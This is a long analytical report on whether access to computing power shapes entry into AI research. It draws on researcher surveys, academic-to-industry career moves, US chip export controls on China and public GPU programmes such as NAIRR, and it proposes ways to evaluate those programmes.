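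Among the CSET respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. The share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%. AI companies evidently did not expect compute to matter less, since the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. *The AI innovation race*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes CSET's caution that such forecasts may reflect self-interest, because people who design algorithms for a living have reason to think that algorithms will matter. The same caution applies to researchers who rate talent above hardware.

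### People who never became respondents

The main weakness of these surveys for studying entry is that they reached only people who had already entered the field. CSET's list included only people who had published at a leading venue or found a job in AI, and a screening question then removed anyone who no longer worked on AI at least some of the time. The survey therefore excluded students who dropped the subject because they had no GPU, as well as researchers who had left.

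Surveys of current researchers miss people who left the field for lack of compute, so a shortage can look milder as it gets worse. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers, or 20%, name compute as their main problem. If the shortage deepens and 150 of them leave, only 50 of the remaining 850, or 6%, will name compute in the next survey.

Researchers who stay in the field adapt their topics to the compute they have. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explained their survey results by saying that academics with little compute had already settled into topics that need little, and so worried less than policymakers expected. One respondent described choosing projects "where I'm not blocked by these things" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. By contrast, Boudou and McKeon observed in their study of supercomputer time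 that researchers who received more of what they needed took up topics they had never worked on before.

Adapting to limited compute affects what researchers study more than how many researchers there are. If there really are lifetimes of good projects for people with few GPUs, a shortage of compute need not keep anyone out. But experienced researchers can find these projects more easily than beginners, who often have to take the topic their supervisor offers. Gelles and Kinoshita conceded that the next set of researchers might benefit from more compute, even if the current ones had learned to manage without it.

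To learn about entry, researchers would have to survey people before they are sorted into or out of the field. They could question final-year computer science students about their plans, follow applicants whom doctoral programmes or compute funders turned down, and trace those who left. They could also ask how much people would give up for a resource instead of how important it is. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) did this with American professors in all sciences and found that the median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. At that rate, the median professor would give up about $850 in pay for the $8,500 that a month on four H100s costs. This suggests that most established academics would not accept much lower pay for better GPUs, though the choices were hypothetical and the study did not price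 compute separately.

### When a lack of compute becomes a lack of talent

A shortage of skilled people may come from an earlier shortage of compute. People learn to train large models mostly by training them, and few universities have the machines. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a gap between universities and companies in both expertise and hardware. A laboratory head who can't find anyone who has run a job on 500 GPUs will report a lack of talent, but the cause may be that hardly any students had 500 GPUs to practise on.

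No one knows how much of the talent shortage arises this way. Respondents to the CSET survey gave other reasons, such as foreign doctoral graduates struggling to stay in the United States and academics leaving for companies. Many of the skills that laboratories want, such as designing a good experiment or writing reliable code, can be learned with little hardware. Limited access to large clusters probably explains much of the shortage of engineers for the largest models, but much less of the shortage elsewhere.

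The distinction matters for policy because the two causes take different amounts of time to fix. More compute could let an existing researcher run a postponed experiment within weeks. If the field instead lacks people who have practised on large clusters, the same compute would take years to help, and only if students got to use it.

### Would public compute widen the gap?

When the CSET team published its results, the United States was considering a National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics compute, data and other support at a proposed cost of $2.25 billion. Gelles and colleagues warned that compute subsidies alone could increase inequality. Heavy users are the most motivated to seek out new compute and know best how to use it, so compute offered to everyone might go mainly to those who already have the most. Instead of a programme that mostly bought hardware, Musser wanted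 more money for education and fewer limits on skilled immigration.

Supporters of public compute reply that access already depends on where people work. Allen and Taufer argue that a promising idea may fail because of its author's institution rather than its merit, and that shared national machines can narrow the gap. They add that regional and mainly undergraduate institutions introduce research to many students who would not otherwise consider it as a career. If so, a few GPUs at such a college might bring in more new researchers than the same GPUs at a university where most students already know what research is.

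From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of existing national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. That fits the warning about heavy users, but these universities also do much of the country's research, so their share would be large even under a fair system. Allen and Taufer also note that little systematic data exists on smaller institutions.

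The two sides are also concerned with different gaps. Giving 1,000 GPUs to a leading university widens its lead over other universities and narrows its distance from the companies. A government that mainly wants academics to study large models might accept this trade-off, but one that wants more people to enter the field probably should not. Researchers who use little compute may also do so because they can't get more, in which case past use is a bad way to judge who would benefit. Hao and colleagues expect the gaps to persist or widen, even as GPUs become more plentiful, unless someone deliberately works to close them.

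More researchers wanted grants than any other kind of government help. When Gelles and colleagues let them select several kinds, 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Grants are attractive because researchers can spend them on any of the other three. In the written comments, some respondents doubted that a government would keep its machines up to date, and one wanted "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware".

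## Whether computing power moves researchers between employers and countries

Surveys of academics exclude researchers who have already left for companies. Career records include them and show a large shift of AI researchers from universities to companies over two decades, but they are much weaker evidence on whether access to GPUs caused it.

### Who leaves universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers by linking their publications to US Census employment records. The share who worked outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves out of academia sped up around 2017, mainly because young researchers left for large, long-established firms.

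Many of the people who account for that rise never held a university post. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, 41% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011 and 42% stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% stayed in academia. Companies that hire these graduates are adding new researchers, so industry can grow this way without taking staff from universities. Compute may influence which employer a graduate picks, but that choice doesn't change the size of the field.

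Departing professors are a much smaller group. For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Seventy of them kept a university affiliation. One left in 2004, and 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. The search probably missed some departures, since it covered an average of 71% of AI professors at the four universities they checked.

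The professors who left in 2018 had received almost 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities, compared with around 5% for those who left between 2005 and 2011. The average university had only seven AI professors, so the departure of one with a typical number of citations would take 14% of the total. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence that the professors who left were unusually highly cited.

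Other studies give better evidence that companies attract the most successful researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that people who worked on deep learning or had more citations were more likely to move to industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the following year than those ten years in with average citations. That ratio combines the effects of age and citations, and it doesn't show how many people moved.

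Companies also seem to recruit researchers whose papers are accepted at conferences. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If more compute helps academics publish, as Boudou and McKeon found for supercomputer time, a university that buys GPUs may also make its researchers easier for companies to hire away.

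### Pay, data, colleagues and compute

Deep learning researchers need more compute than most, so their readiness to leave fits the idea that access to GPUs attracts them. But companies also paid more for deep learning skills after 2012. Jurowetzki and colleagues include access to compute among the possible motives but had no salary data, so they could not separate its effect from that of pay. Akcigit and colleagues measured pay but not compute, so they could not separate the two either.

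One study found that the pay needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned on average 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

A company usually offers pay, data, colleagues and compute together. When a professor accepts, it shows that they preferred the whole offer to the university post, but not which part of it mattered. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) cites compute, data and the prospect of a profitable stock market listing as attractions. To separate the effects of pay and compute, economists would need to compare offers with the same pay but different numbers of GPUs, or the reverse.

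A rough calculation suggests that compute could matter as much as pay for some people. The median professor in Bertolotti and colleagues' survey would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. A researcher who earns $150,000 and would earn 63% more in industry would get a raise of about $95,000. At the median professor's rate, that raise is equivalent to $950,000 a year in research funding, enough to rent 37 H100s all year at late-2026 prices. A few dozen GPUs is a lot for one academic but may not be for a researcher at a leading company. However, few of the professors surveyed would have been thinking of sums this large.

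Access to computing power clearly does not explain some moves. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's data, 62 founded start-ups, and others joined financial firms such as American Express, which were not leaders in AI hardware. The start-ups raised an average of $23 million in less than two years, so their founders could have moved for the money alone.

AI companies also hire people whose own research needs few GPUs. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian account of an article in The Atlantic, reports that four AI companies employ more than 80 current and former professors, among them philosophers, physicists and an economist. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economists within about three months to study AI's effect on jobs. These people may have moved for influence, higher pay or an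 inside view of the technology. Computer scientists may move for the same reasons, so their moves don't prove that they wanted more GPUs.

Researchers also move between companies that all have huge clusters, and a shortage of compute cannot explain many of these moves. The Next Web reports that elite researchers keep changing laboratories despite offers of almost anything money can buy, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that new hires come for the pay.

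### Researchers with two employers

Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time, so economists can compare the same person's work in both settings. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965 such people in AI. It compared each person's papers written mostly with university co-authors to their papers from the same year written mostly with company co-authors, adjusting for the university and the team's experience.

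At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of this gap disappeared when Yue compared papers by the same person. Company involvement was then associated with 12 to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical model, after adjusting for differences between fields.

The 44% figure compares a paper entirely under company affiliations with one with none. Only 5% of the papers in the sample were fully corporate. In the same model, a paper with a third of its authorship under company affiliations would receive about 13% more citations than one with none.

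Yue argues that company resources explain the gain, because the effect was larger at companies with more resources. But he had no data on GPUs and measured a company's resources by how many other papers it published that year. A company that publishes a lot also has more colleagues to learn from, more engineers and probably more data. Researchers may also save their best ideas for the company team, and companies may hold back weak papers. Yue therefore describes his main estimate as a conditional correlation rather than the effect of working with a company.

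Joint posts could let universities keep a professor who would otherwise leave completely, but the professor may have less time for students. Yue gives the example of Joelle Pineau, who spent half her time on research at McGill University while working for Facebook and had given up teaching.

### GPUs per researcher

Technology companies now openly use compute to recruit researchers. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that people he was recruiting asked for as few staff and as many GPUs as possible. He also promised that Meta's new AI laboratory would have more compute per researcher than any other company. Zuckerberg had a strong interest in presenting data centres as an attraction, because he had just committed enormous sums to them. Meta was also reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million, so its success in hiring them does not show that the GPUs mattered.

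Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which draws on reporting by The Information, lists several professors who joined AI companies in 2026, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both went to Meta. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said that after using a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. This is one person's view, but it suggests that computing power might do more to keep researchers in companies than to attract them.

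Competing for recruits by offering more GPUs per researcher could limit how many people a laboratory hires. A laboratory with 20,000 research GPUs and 200 researchers has 100 GPUs per researcher. If it hires 50 more people without buying more chips, that falls to 80, and its offer to the next recruit becomes less attractive. Such a laboratory might prefer to hire a few well-known researchers from its rivals instead of training beginners.

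### University clusters and new professors

In 2020 the University of Florida announced a $70 million partnership with Nvidia to build an AI supercomputer and planned to hire 100 professors who work on AI. The university could probably have filled 100 funded posts without the supercomputer, since academic jobs attract many applicants, but the supercomputer may have changed which candidates accepted.

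Suppose half the people who receive an offer accept it, so the university has to make 200 offers to fill 100 posts. If a supercomputer raises the acceptance rate to 60%, the university needs only 167 offers and can be choosier. It still hires 100 professors, because the number of posts depends on the salary budget.

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. According to a Yale report cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), $150 million of the gift was for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. The original plans also included ten professorships. When a professor joins Kempner, the post, the engineers, the Harvard name and the GPUs may all have played a part.

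The Kempner Institute now has 1,144 GPUs. Its executive director says in the Harvard Gazette's *Massive increase of computing power for Kempner Institute* that very few academic institutions offer so much compute to a community this size. The standard rules still limit each user to 16 GPUs at once, which is four times the median in Hao and colleagues' sample of published papers but far fewer than a leading company can offer.

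Harvard is also considering a second cluster of about the same size, costing roughly $25 million, for the whole university. Kempner gives its own members priority on its GPUs, so it can offer that access to recruits. A cluster that everyone can use is less of an incentive for any one recruit, but it could help more students get started.

University staff who run clusters have long called them a recruiting tool. EdTech Magazine quoted Paul Henderson of the University of Virginia saying this in 2019, when his computer science department had just hired 12 professors in a year. But Henderson also said that the new professors had strained the department's computing resources, and that professors helped pay for clusters with grants and the start-up money they received on joining. The university therefore bought at least some of the GPUs after it had hired the professors.

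The same thing may partly explain Wang and colleagues' finding that computing platforms help universities recruit leading researchers. Universities could check their own records to see whether candidates accepted offers more often after a new cluster opened, and whether acceptance rose more among people who train neural networks than among theorists, who have little use for GPUs.

### Chip controls on China

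In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to Chinese companies and academic institutions. These controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment in removing access to computing power. The A100 had just become the third most popular chip in published AI research, according to Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023).

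Analysts quoted by Science|Business expected considerable harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought that stockpiles would reduce the harm at first, but that AI research could suffer within one to two years if the United States enforced the rules effectively. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the performance limit was meant to stay fixed, so the controls would cover more of the market as chips improved. The outlet contacted several Chinese researchers, but none replied.

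The loss of access was only partial. Nvidia sold slower versions of its chips in China for a time, and Chinese companies have since bought gaming cards in large numbers. The company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which exchange data more slowly than H100s. Its engineers worked hard on low-precision arithmetic and on reducing the delays when chips exchange data. The export controls probably encouraged this work, but American companies also want cheaper training, so some of it might have happened anyway.

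DeepSeek's experience shows how one company adapted to the chip controls, but not whether students at ordinary Chinese universities gave up AI, changed topics or went abroad. Publication records could help answer this, but a simple comparison of the years before and after the controls would be misleading. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. China lifted most of its pandemic travel restrictions in January 2023, which made leaving easier regardless of access to chips.

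A better study would compare Chinese laboratories that had large stocks of A100s in 2022 with similar laboratories that had few. If losing compute drives people out, the second group should have lost more researchers or recruited fewer students. Even if few researchers left, some may have wanted to move somewhere with more GPUs but been unable to. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers from universities that it links to the Chinese military, and some of these universities were also cut off from chips.

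The US-born share of AI researchers in American industry fell by 5.5 percentage points over the period that Akcigit and colleagues studied, while the Chinese-born share rose by 3.8 points and the Indian-born share by 2 points. Many of the Chinese- and Indian-born researchers may have come as students and found jobs after graduating. American universities, salaries and visas all affected whether they came and stayed, and the records don't include how much compute they had in either country.

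### When a teacher leaves

When a professor joins a company, the move can later affect who enters AI research if students lose a supervisor or a course. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* mentions cancelled courses and fewer chances for students to work with leading researchers.

Gofman and Jin looked for such an effect in the number of graduates who founded AI start-ups. They compared changes across 84 universities, adjusting for each university's usual level, the year and its computer science ranking. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded an AI company. An earlier version of the work, summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), put the decline at 13%, so the estimate depends heavily on the data used.

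Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because students who had already enrolled could still learn from a professor before the professor left, whereas later students could not. Start-ups in other areas of information technology did not decline, which makes a general problem at the affected universities less likely. In the 2024 Journal of Finance version of the paper, Gofman and Jin still consider lost knowledge the explanation most consistent with their results.

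The effect is small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder every 30 years at the average university. The number of founders is also a poor measure of the number of researchers, because a graduate who doesn't start a company may take a research job at Google instead, which would increase the number of researchers.

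Gofman and Jin found that faculty departures did not measurably reduce a university's ability to attract talented doctoral students. They measured talent by counting winners of prestigious AI fellowships. Such students have a choice of supervisors and can go elsewhere if one leaves. The count misses students who would have discovered AI in a course that the university cancelled.

Companies replace some of the lost training. Michael Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press report that Meta lets some students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work in its research laboratory while taking a doctorate at a local university. Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the first Llama paper, trained this way. These students get access to Meta's GPUs, but the company decides how many places to offer.

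How much these departures reduce entry to the field depends largely on how quickly universities refill the posts. Suppose that all 40 professors who left in 2018 stopped taking students, that each had taken one new doctoral student a year, and that their posts stayed empty for three years. That would remove 120 doctoral places. If two-thirds of the students found another supervisor, 40 would not start a doctorate, and the field would have fewer new researchers only about five years later. If universities refilled the posts within a year, about 13 students would not start.

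## Programmes that give researchers free or subsidised computing

Universities and companies give compute mostly to people they have already admitted or hired. Several programmes also offer it to outsiders, but they differ in how much they give and how much experience they require.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it | How it allots time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Colab and Kaggle | One or two older GPUs in a web browser | Anyone with an account | Session or weekly limits |
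| TPU Research Cloud | Google's own AI chips | Anyone whose plan Google accepts | Short application |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, US | Supercomputer time, cloud credits, access to models | People working at eligible US organisations | Three-page proposal and peer review |
| Nexus, US | AI supercomputer at Georgia Tech | Mostly researchers elsewhere in the US | Peer review through a national system |
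| AI Research Resource, UK | Supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge | British researchers and some companies | Competitive calls |
| IndiaAI Mission | GPU rental at a discount | Universities, students, researchers and start-ups | Application |
| University of Cape Town cluster | GPU cluster, not yet open | Researchers at several African institutions | Rules still to come |

### Free notebooks and donated chips

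Google owns both of the best-known free notebook services. Colab usually gives free users a T4, a 2018 data-centre GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, for up to 12 hours at a time, but doesn't promise that one will be available. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, has generally allowed about 30 hours of GPU time a week. At that rate, a project that needs 2,880 hours on one GPU would take 96 weeks. Users don't need a research proposal or a university affiliation, so these services probably reach more complete beginners than any other programme in the table. But Google doesn't report how many users go on to do research, and many are presumably learning data science for other jobs.

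TPU Research Cloud offers much more computing power. It gives researchers free time on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google designed for neural networks, and asks them to share their results or code openly in return. Applicants don't need a university post.

Its best-known users are the volunteers who founded EleutherAI. They met on the chat service Discord in July 2020 and set out to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described but not released. Using Google's donated chips, they trained and released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, that June. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations. At the efficiency that MIT FutureTech assumes, that would take about 10,000 H100-hours and cost $30,000 at late-2026 rents, more than most volunteers could pay. The cloud company CoreWeave then provided the GPUs for a model with 20 billion parameters.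 In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists it among the partners contributing to the American public programme.

Donated compute made EleutherAI's large models possible. It is less certain that it turned the group's members into researchers, because several already knew how to train neural networks and might have entered the field another way. The group also relied on work that needed few GPUs, such as assembling a huge text dataset for training. Most importantly, EleutherAI is famous because it succeeded, so nobody can tell from its example how often donated compute produces researchers. To estimate that, Google would have to publish what became of everyone else who received TPUs.

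### The American public programme

The NSF-led National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot started in January 2024. It combines time on public supercomputers with credits and software from companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal, and applicants hear back within three months. Successful applicants need another one to three weeks to get set up, and then have to use their allocation within 12 months.

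Reviewers consider the team's knowledge and experience, and Dahan and colleagues list a lack of demonstrated experience at a similar scale as a common reason proposals run into trouble. A newcomer may therefore need to have already used a lot of compute to get a large allocation. NAIRR has partly solved this problem by adding a start-up route, in which researchers fill in an online form, get an answer within two weeks, and can receive up to three months on one machine. ACCESS, the NSF programme that replaced XSEDE, goes further and gives small allocations to anyone eligible who writes a paragraph describing their plans, according to Apon (2026), in *Resources and Funding Opportunities for Research and Education*.

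The NAIRR pilot supplies computing but doesn't fund the research done with it (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*). By April 2025, researchers using it had brought funding from 11 federal agencies and from foundations. A typical award therefore probably gave more computing to a group that already had money for salaries.

More than 150 groups applied in the first round of the NAIRR pilot, and 35 received awards. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* reports that many awards went to large research universities, which could meet the tight deadline more easily. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours* confirms that resources were given out first come, first served. Brookings proposed setting some aside for smaller institutions that needed longer to apply.

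By April 2025 the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, a success rate of at most 58%. Some of the remaining requests may still have been under review, but NSF's published totals don't separate these from refusals. They also don't show how many successful applicants were using such machines for the first time.

The public machines are small by industry standards. Those that Dahan and colleagues list have a total of about 1,360 H100s and closely related chips, which NAIRR users share with other researchers. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Donations have also proved unreliable. In January 2026, the list of company contributions showed Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as paused.

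New public machines will help. NSF spent $20 million on Nexus, and Georgia Tech must make at least 90% of the machine's capacity available to the national research community through ACCESS (Georgia Tech, 2026). NSF is also turning the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. Bruch (2026) reports that the centre that will run it has $35 million over five years. That $7 million a year is for coordination, training and support, not for a large new stock of GPUs.

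### Britain, India and South Africa

The UK's AI Research Resource has far more GPUs than the machines on the NAIRR list. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which combine an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. If they ran all year, these chips could in principle supply over 16,000 of the four-GPU months priced at the start of this report, far more than the number of people who start AI doctorates in Britain each year. But a few large projects can use most of the machine, so you can't tell from its size how many beginners it serves.

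UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, is spending a further £76 million on four national computing centres. According to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*, a simpler application system is partly meant to reach people who have never used a supercomputer. The funder could easily check whether it does by asking new users when they register if they have used one before. Not all of the money is for AI hardware. University College London's £19.5 million machine will have more than 37,000 ordinary processor cores, which are better suited to many scientific simulations than to neural networks.

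India subsidises GPU rental through the IndiaAI Mission, which by late 2025 offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about ₹65 an hour. At that rate, renting four GPUs for a month would cost roughly $2,000. A university would pay ₹2.55 million to ₹5 million to buy one H100, according to Mint. The lower of those prices would cover 39,000 hours of rental at the average subsidised rate, or about four and a half years of continuous use of one GPU.

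Indian universities nevertheless complain that they benefit little. Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint that academia's share of GPU use and compute subsidies had been "very small". He gave no figure, and his university would gain from a larger share. But his claim is plausible because the mission also supports companies that train large models. In 2025 it allotted one of them, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for about six months, which is equivalent to using four GPUs for about 6,200 months. An official breakdown of GPU-hours by type of user would show whether he is right.

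Universities also told Mint that they needed more predictable access. A doctoral student can't plan several years of work around GPUs that may not be available next year. Some universities are therefore pooling what they have. Cochin University of Science and Technology rents time on its 24 A100s to researchers from other institutions, and RV University may share machines with its neighbours.

Kakani wants every grant from India's national research foundation to include a fixed number of GPU-hours. An advantage over NAIRR is that the same award could pay for a student and the GPUs the student needs. But the plan would help only people who can already win a research grant and the people they hire.

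The University of Cape Town aims for its planned cluster to have about 100 active users in the first year and 300 within three years, at five or more institutions, according to iAfrica. In 2024, 1,103 authors worked on African languages, so 300 users would be a substantial group. However, the university already helps to run a research cloud with over 600 active users, mainly in fields such as astronomy and bioinformatics. If some of them switch to the new cluster, the university could meet its target without many new researchers. The project also includes training for early-career researchers and a study of what keeps people from using the machines, so it may produce better evidence on entry into AI research than larger programmes have.

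### Why location still matters

Researchers can use GPUs remotely, so a student in Wyoming can run a job on a machine in Atlanta almost as easily as a student in Atlanta can. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, but people elsewhere can rent GPUs in them over the internet. Access depends more on who may use a machine and what it costs them than on where the machine is.

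Public programmes usually serve researchers in the country that pays for them. NAIRR users must work through an organisation in the United States, although most of its machines are open to non-citizens. A student in Nairobi can't use it from home but may be able to after moving to an American university. The move increases the number of AI researchers worldwide only if the student would otherwise have left the field.

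Commercial GPU prices are similar around the world, but incomes differ. India set the standard stipend for new doctoral students at ₹37,000 a month in 2023. Renting four H100s for a month at late-2026 prices would cost about 20 months of that stipend. A fall in GPU prices could therefore remove a financial barrier in India that hardly exists for a funded student in California.

Access also remains unequal within countries. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 leading American research universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that have historically received little federal research money and $14.9 million in the others. Researchers in the states with less federal money can apply to use the same national machines, but they often have fewer staff to help with proposals. Allen and Taufer suggest that these researchers may find it easier to join large projects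 than to lead them.

### From a grant to a new researcher

To become a researcher through a free computing programme, a person has to hear about it, apply, win computing time, get their software running, find a supervisor and find a paid post. Suppose 10,000 students could benefit from a programme. If 20% hear of it, 10% of those apply and half of the applicants win, there are 100 winners. If 80% of them get their software to work, half of those find good supervision and half of those find a post, 20 become researchers. With enough GPUs for every applicant, the number would double to 40 if employers created 20 more posts. Without those posts, more people would compete for the same 20.

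Awareness of these programmes is the easiest step to improve. Internet2 reports that more than 800 people attended a webinar on how to apply to NAIRR, though anyone who signed up had already heard of the programme. Applying is harder for staff with heavy teaching loads, because even for a three-page proposal they must estimate the GPU-hours they need and justify the estimate with tests.

Researchers who win free access to computing can't always use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a research team at an American university that won 25 seats on a company's AI service. The university required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. Lavinda, who led the team, did so and received an automatic ticket number, but she had no substantive answer after 18 days or when she published the paper. This is one participant's account of one case, so it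 can't show how common such delays are. But the company could count the seats as awarded while the students were still waiting for permission to use them.

Many researchers still need technical help once they have permission to use the computers. Brookings points out that more GPUs can't make up for a lack of research scientists and support staff at smaller universities. The NAIRR classroom programme assumes that an instructor or teaching assistant will handle most technical problems, which may exclude colleges where nobody has the skills. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a workshop report for NSF, recommended special training for minority-serving institutions and universities outside the top research tier. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) has assigned a named specialist to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on one of its machines.

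Easier software may also reach many more people. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) found from 16 months of records that about 35,000 people ran jobs through science gateways, websites that let them use a supercomputer without learning to operate one, while about 11,500 ran jobs directly. Gateway users consumed only 3% of the computing. This fits Furman and Teodoridis's view that the Kinect attracted researchers more by reducing the skill required than by being cheap. Bruch (2026) reports in *New NSF Interactive Discovery Laboratory Includes Team from San Diego Supercomputer Center* that in August 2026 NSF announced $9 million for a project to provide browser-based access to several national computing centres.

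Compute programmes have the least influence over the last two steps because they rarely pay supervisors or create jobs. A 12-month allocation also covers only a fifth of a five-year doctorate, so a professor who isn't sure of getting more GPUs next year may use this year's to finish a paper with existing students instead of taking on a new student.

### Counting projects and counting people

NAIRR's published totals count several different things.

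| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approved projects | 350 | Antypas |
| April 2025 | Projects on public resources plus projects on company resources | 438 | Antypas |
| January 2026 | Projects | over 620 | Apon |
| January 2026 | Classrooms | 61 | Apon |
| November 2026 | Research teams and educators | about 900 | Allen and Taufer |

The April 2025 totals differ because some projects received more than one resource. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot had reached over 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. By September 2026, NSF was reporting more than 800 research projects.

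None of these figures is a count of new researchers. One NAIRR classroom award supports a course at Berkeley with 122 students. Nobody has published what share of such students later do AI research, or how many of those would have done so anyway. If the share were 5%, that would be about six people, and if four of them would have done so anyway, the award would have produced two entrants. A research award to a professor with two existing doctoral students also counts as one project but produces no entrants. 800 projects could therefore have brought in several hundred new researchers or very few.

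It is also unclear who should count as an AI researcher. NAIRR supports work on crop pests and on planning cancer treatment, and many of the people involved will remain agricultural or medical scientists. User counts have the same problem, because most gateway users in White and colleagues' records used only two services, one for predicting protein shapes and one for building evolutionary trees. They were using a supercomputer for biology, and few were likely to take up research on computing.

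Lavinda examined the public terms of ten access programmes, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. AI models helped to classify the documents. She suggests that programmes record how many winners use their award, how soon they start and whether they are still active after, for example, 90 days. These measures would be easy to collect and would show at what stage winners drop out, but counting how many go on to enter AI research would require following them for years.

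### A test at the award line

The best available test would compare applicants who narrowly won compute with those who narrowly missed it. Suppose a programme funds proposals that reviewers score at 70 or above. Applicants with 71 and 69 are probably very similar, so a sudden difference in later careers at the cutoff would be due mostly to the award. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used it to study Dutch grants for early-career researchers. Applicants just above the cutoff won more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below, partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying.

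A compute programme could compare what happens to the students of successful and unsuccessful applicants. NAIRR already asks every team to list all its members, including students, with their names and affiliations. NSF could match these students to publication and employment records and see how many were doing AI research three and five years later. It should also record the students each team recruits after the decision, since the award may affect recruitment more than it affects the students already there.

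NAIRR's procedure would complicate the test. A committee matches successful projects to machines and can change the amount they receive. In the first year, timing mattered as well as quality. Researchers would have to use the original reviews, assuming reviewers gave scores, to estimate how much scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of an award. They should also classify applicants by their first attempt, because a team that fails in March may succeed in June, and ask unsuccessful teams whether they got GPUs elsewhere.

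The sample would have to be large. Suppose 30% of students on teams that were narrowly rejected are still in AI research after three years. With 100 students on each side of the cutoff, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 percentage points, a threshold that would fall to about 6 points with 1,000 on each side. A single year of NAIRR decisions would not cover enough students, so NSF would need to combine several years or work with other countries' programmes.

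A lottery would be simpler and more reliable. A programme with 200 good proposals from newcomers and enough GPUs for 100 could draw the winners at random, so that the two groups would differ only by chance. It could also offer half the winners a mentor, to test whether technical help and supervision add to the benefit of GPUs. Either study would still have to check whether winning teams had simply recruited students from losing ones.

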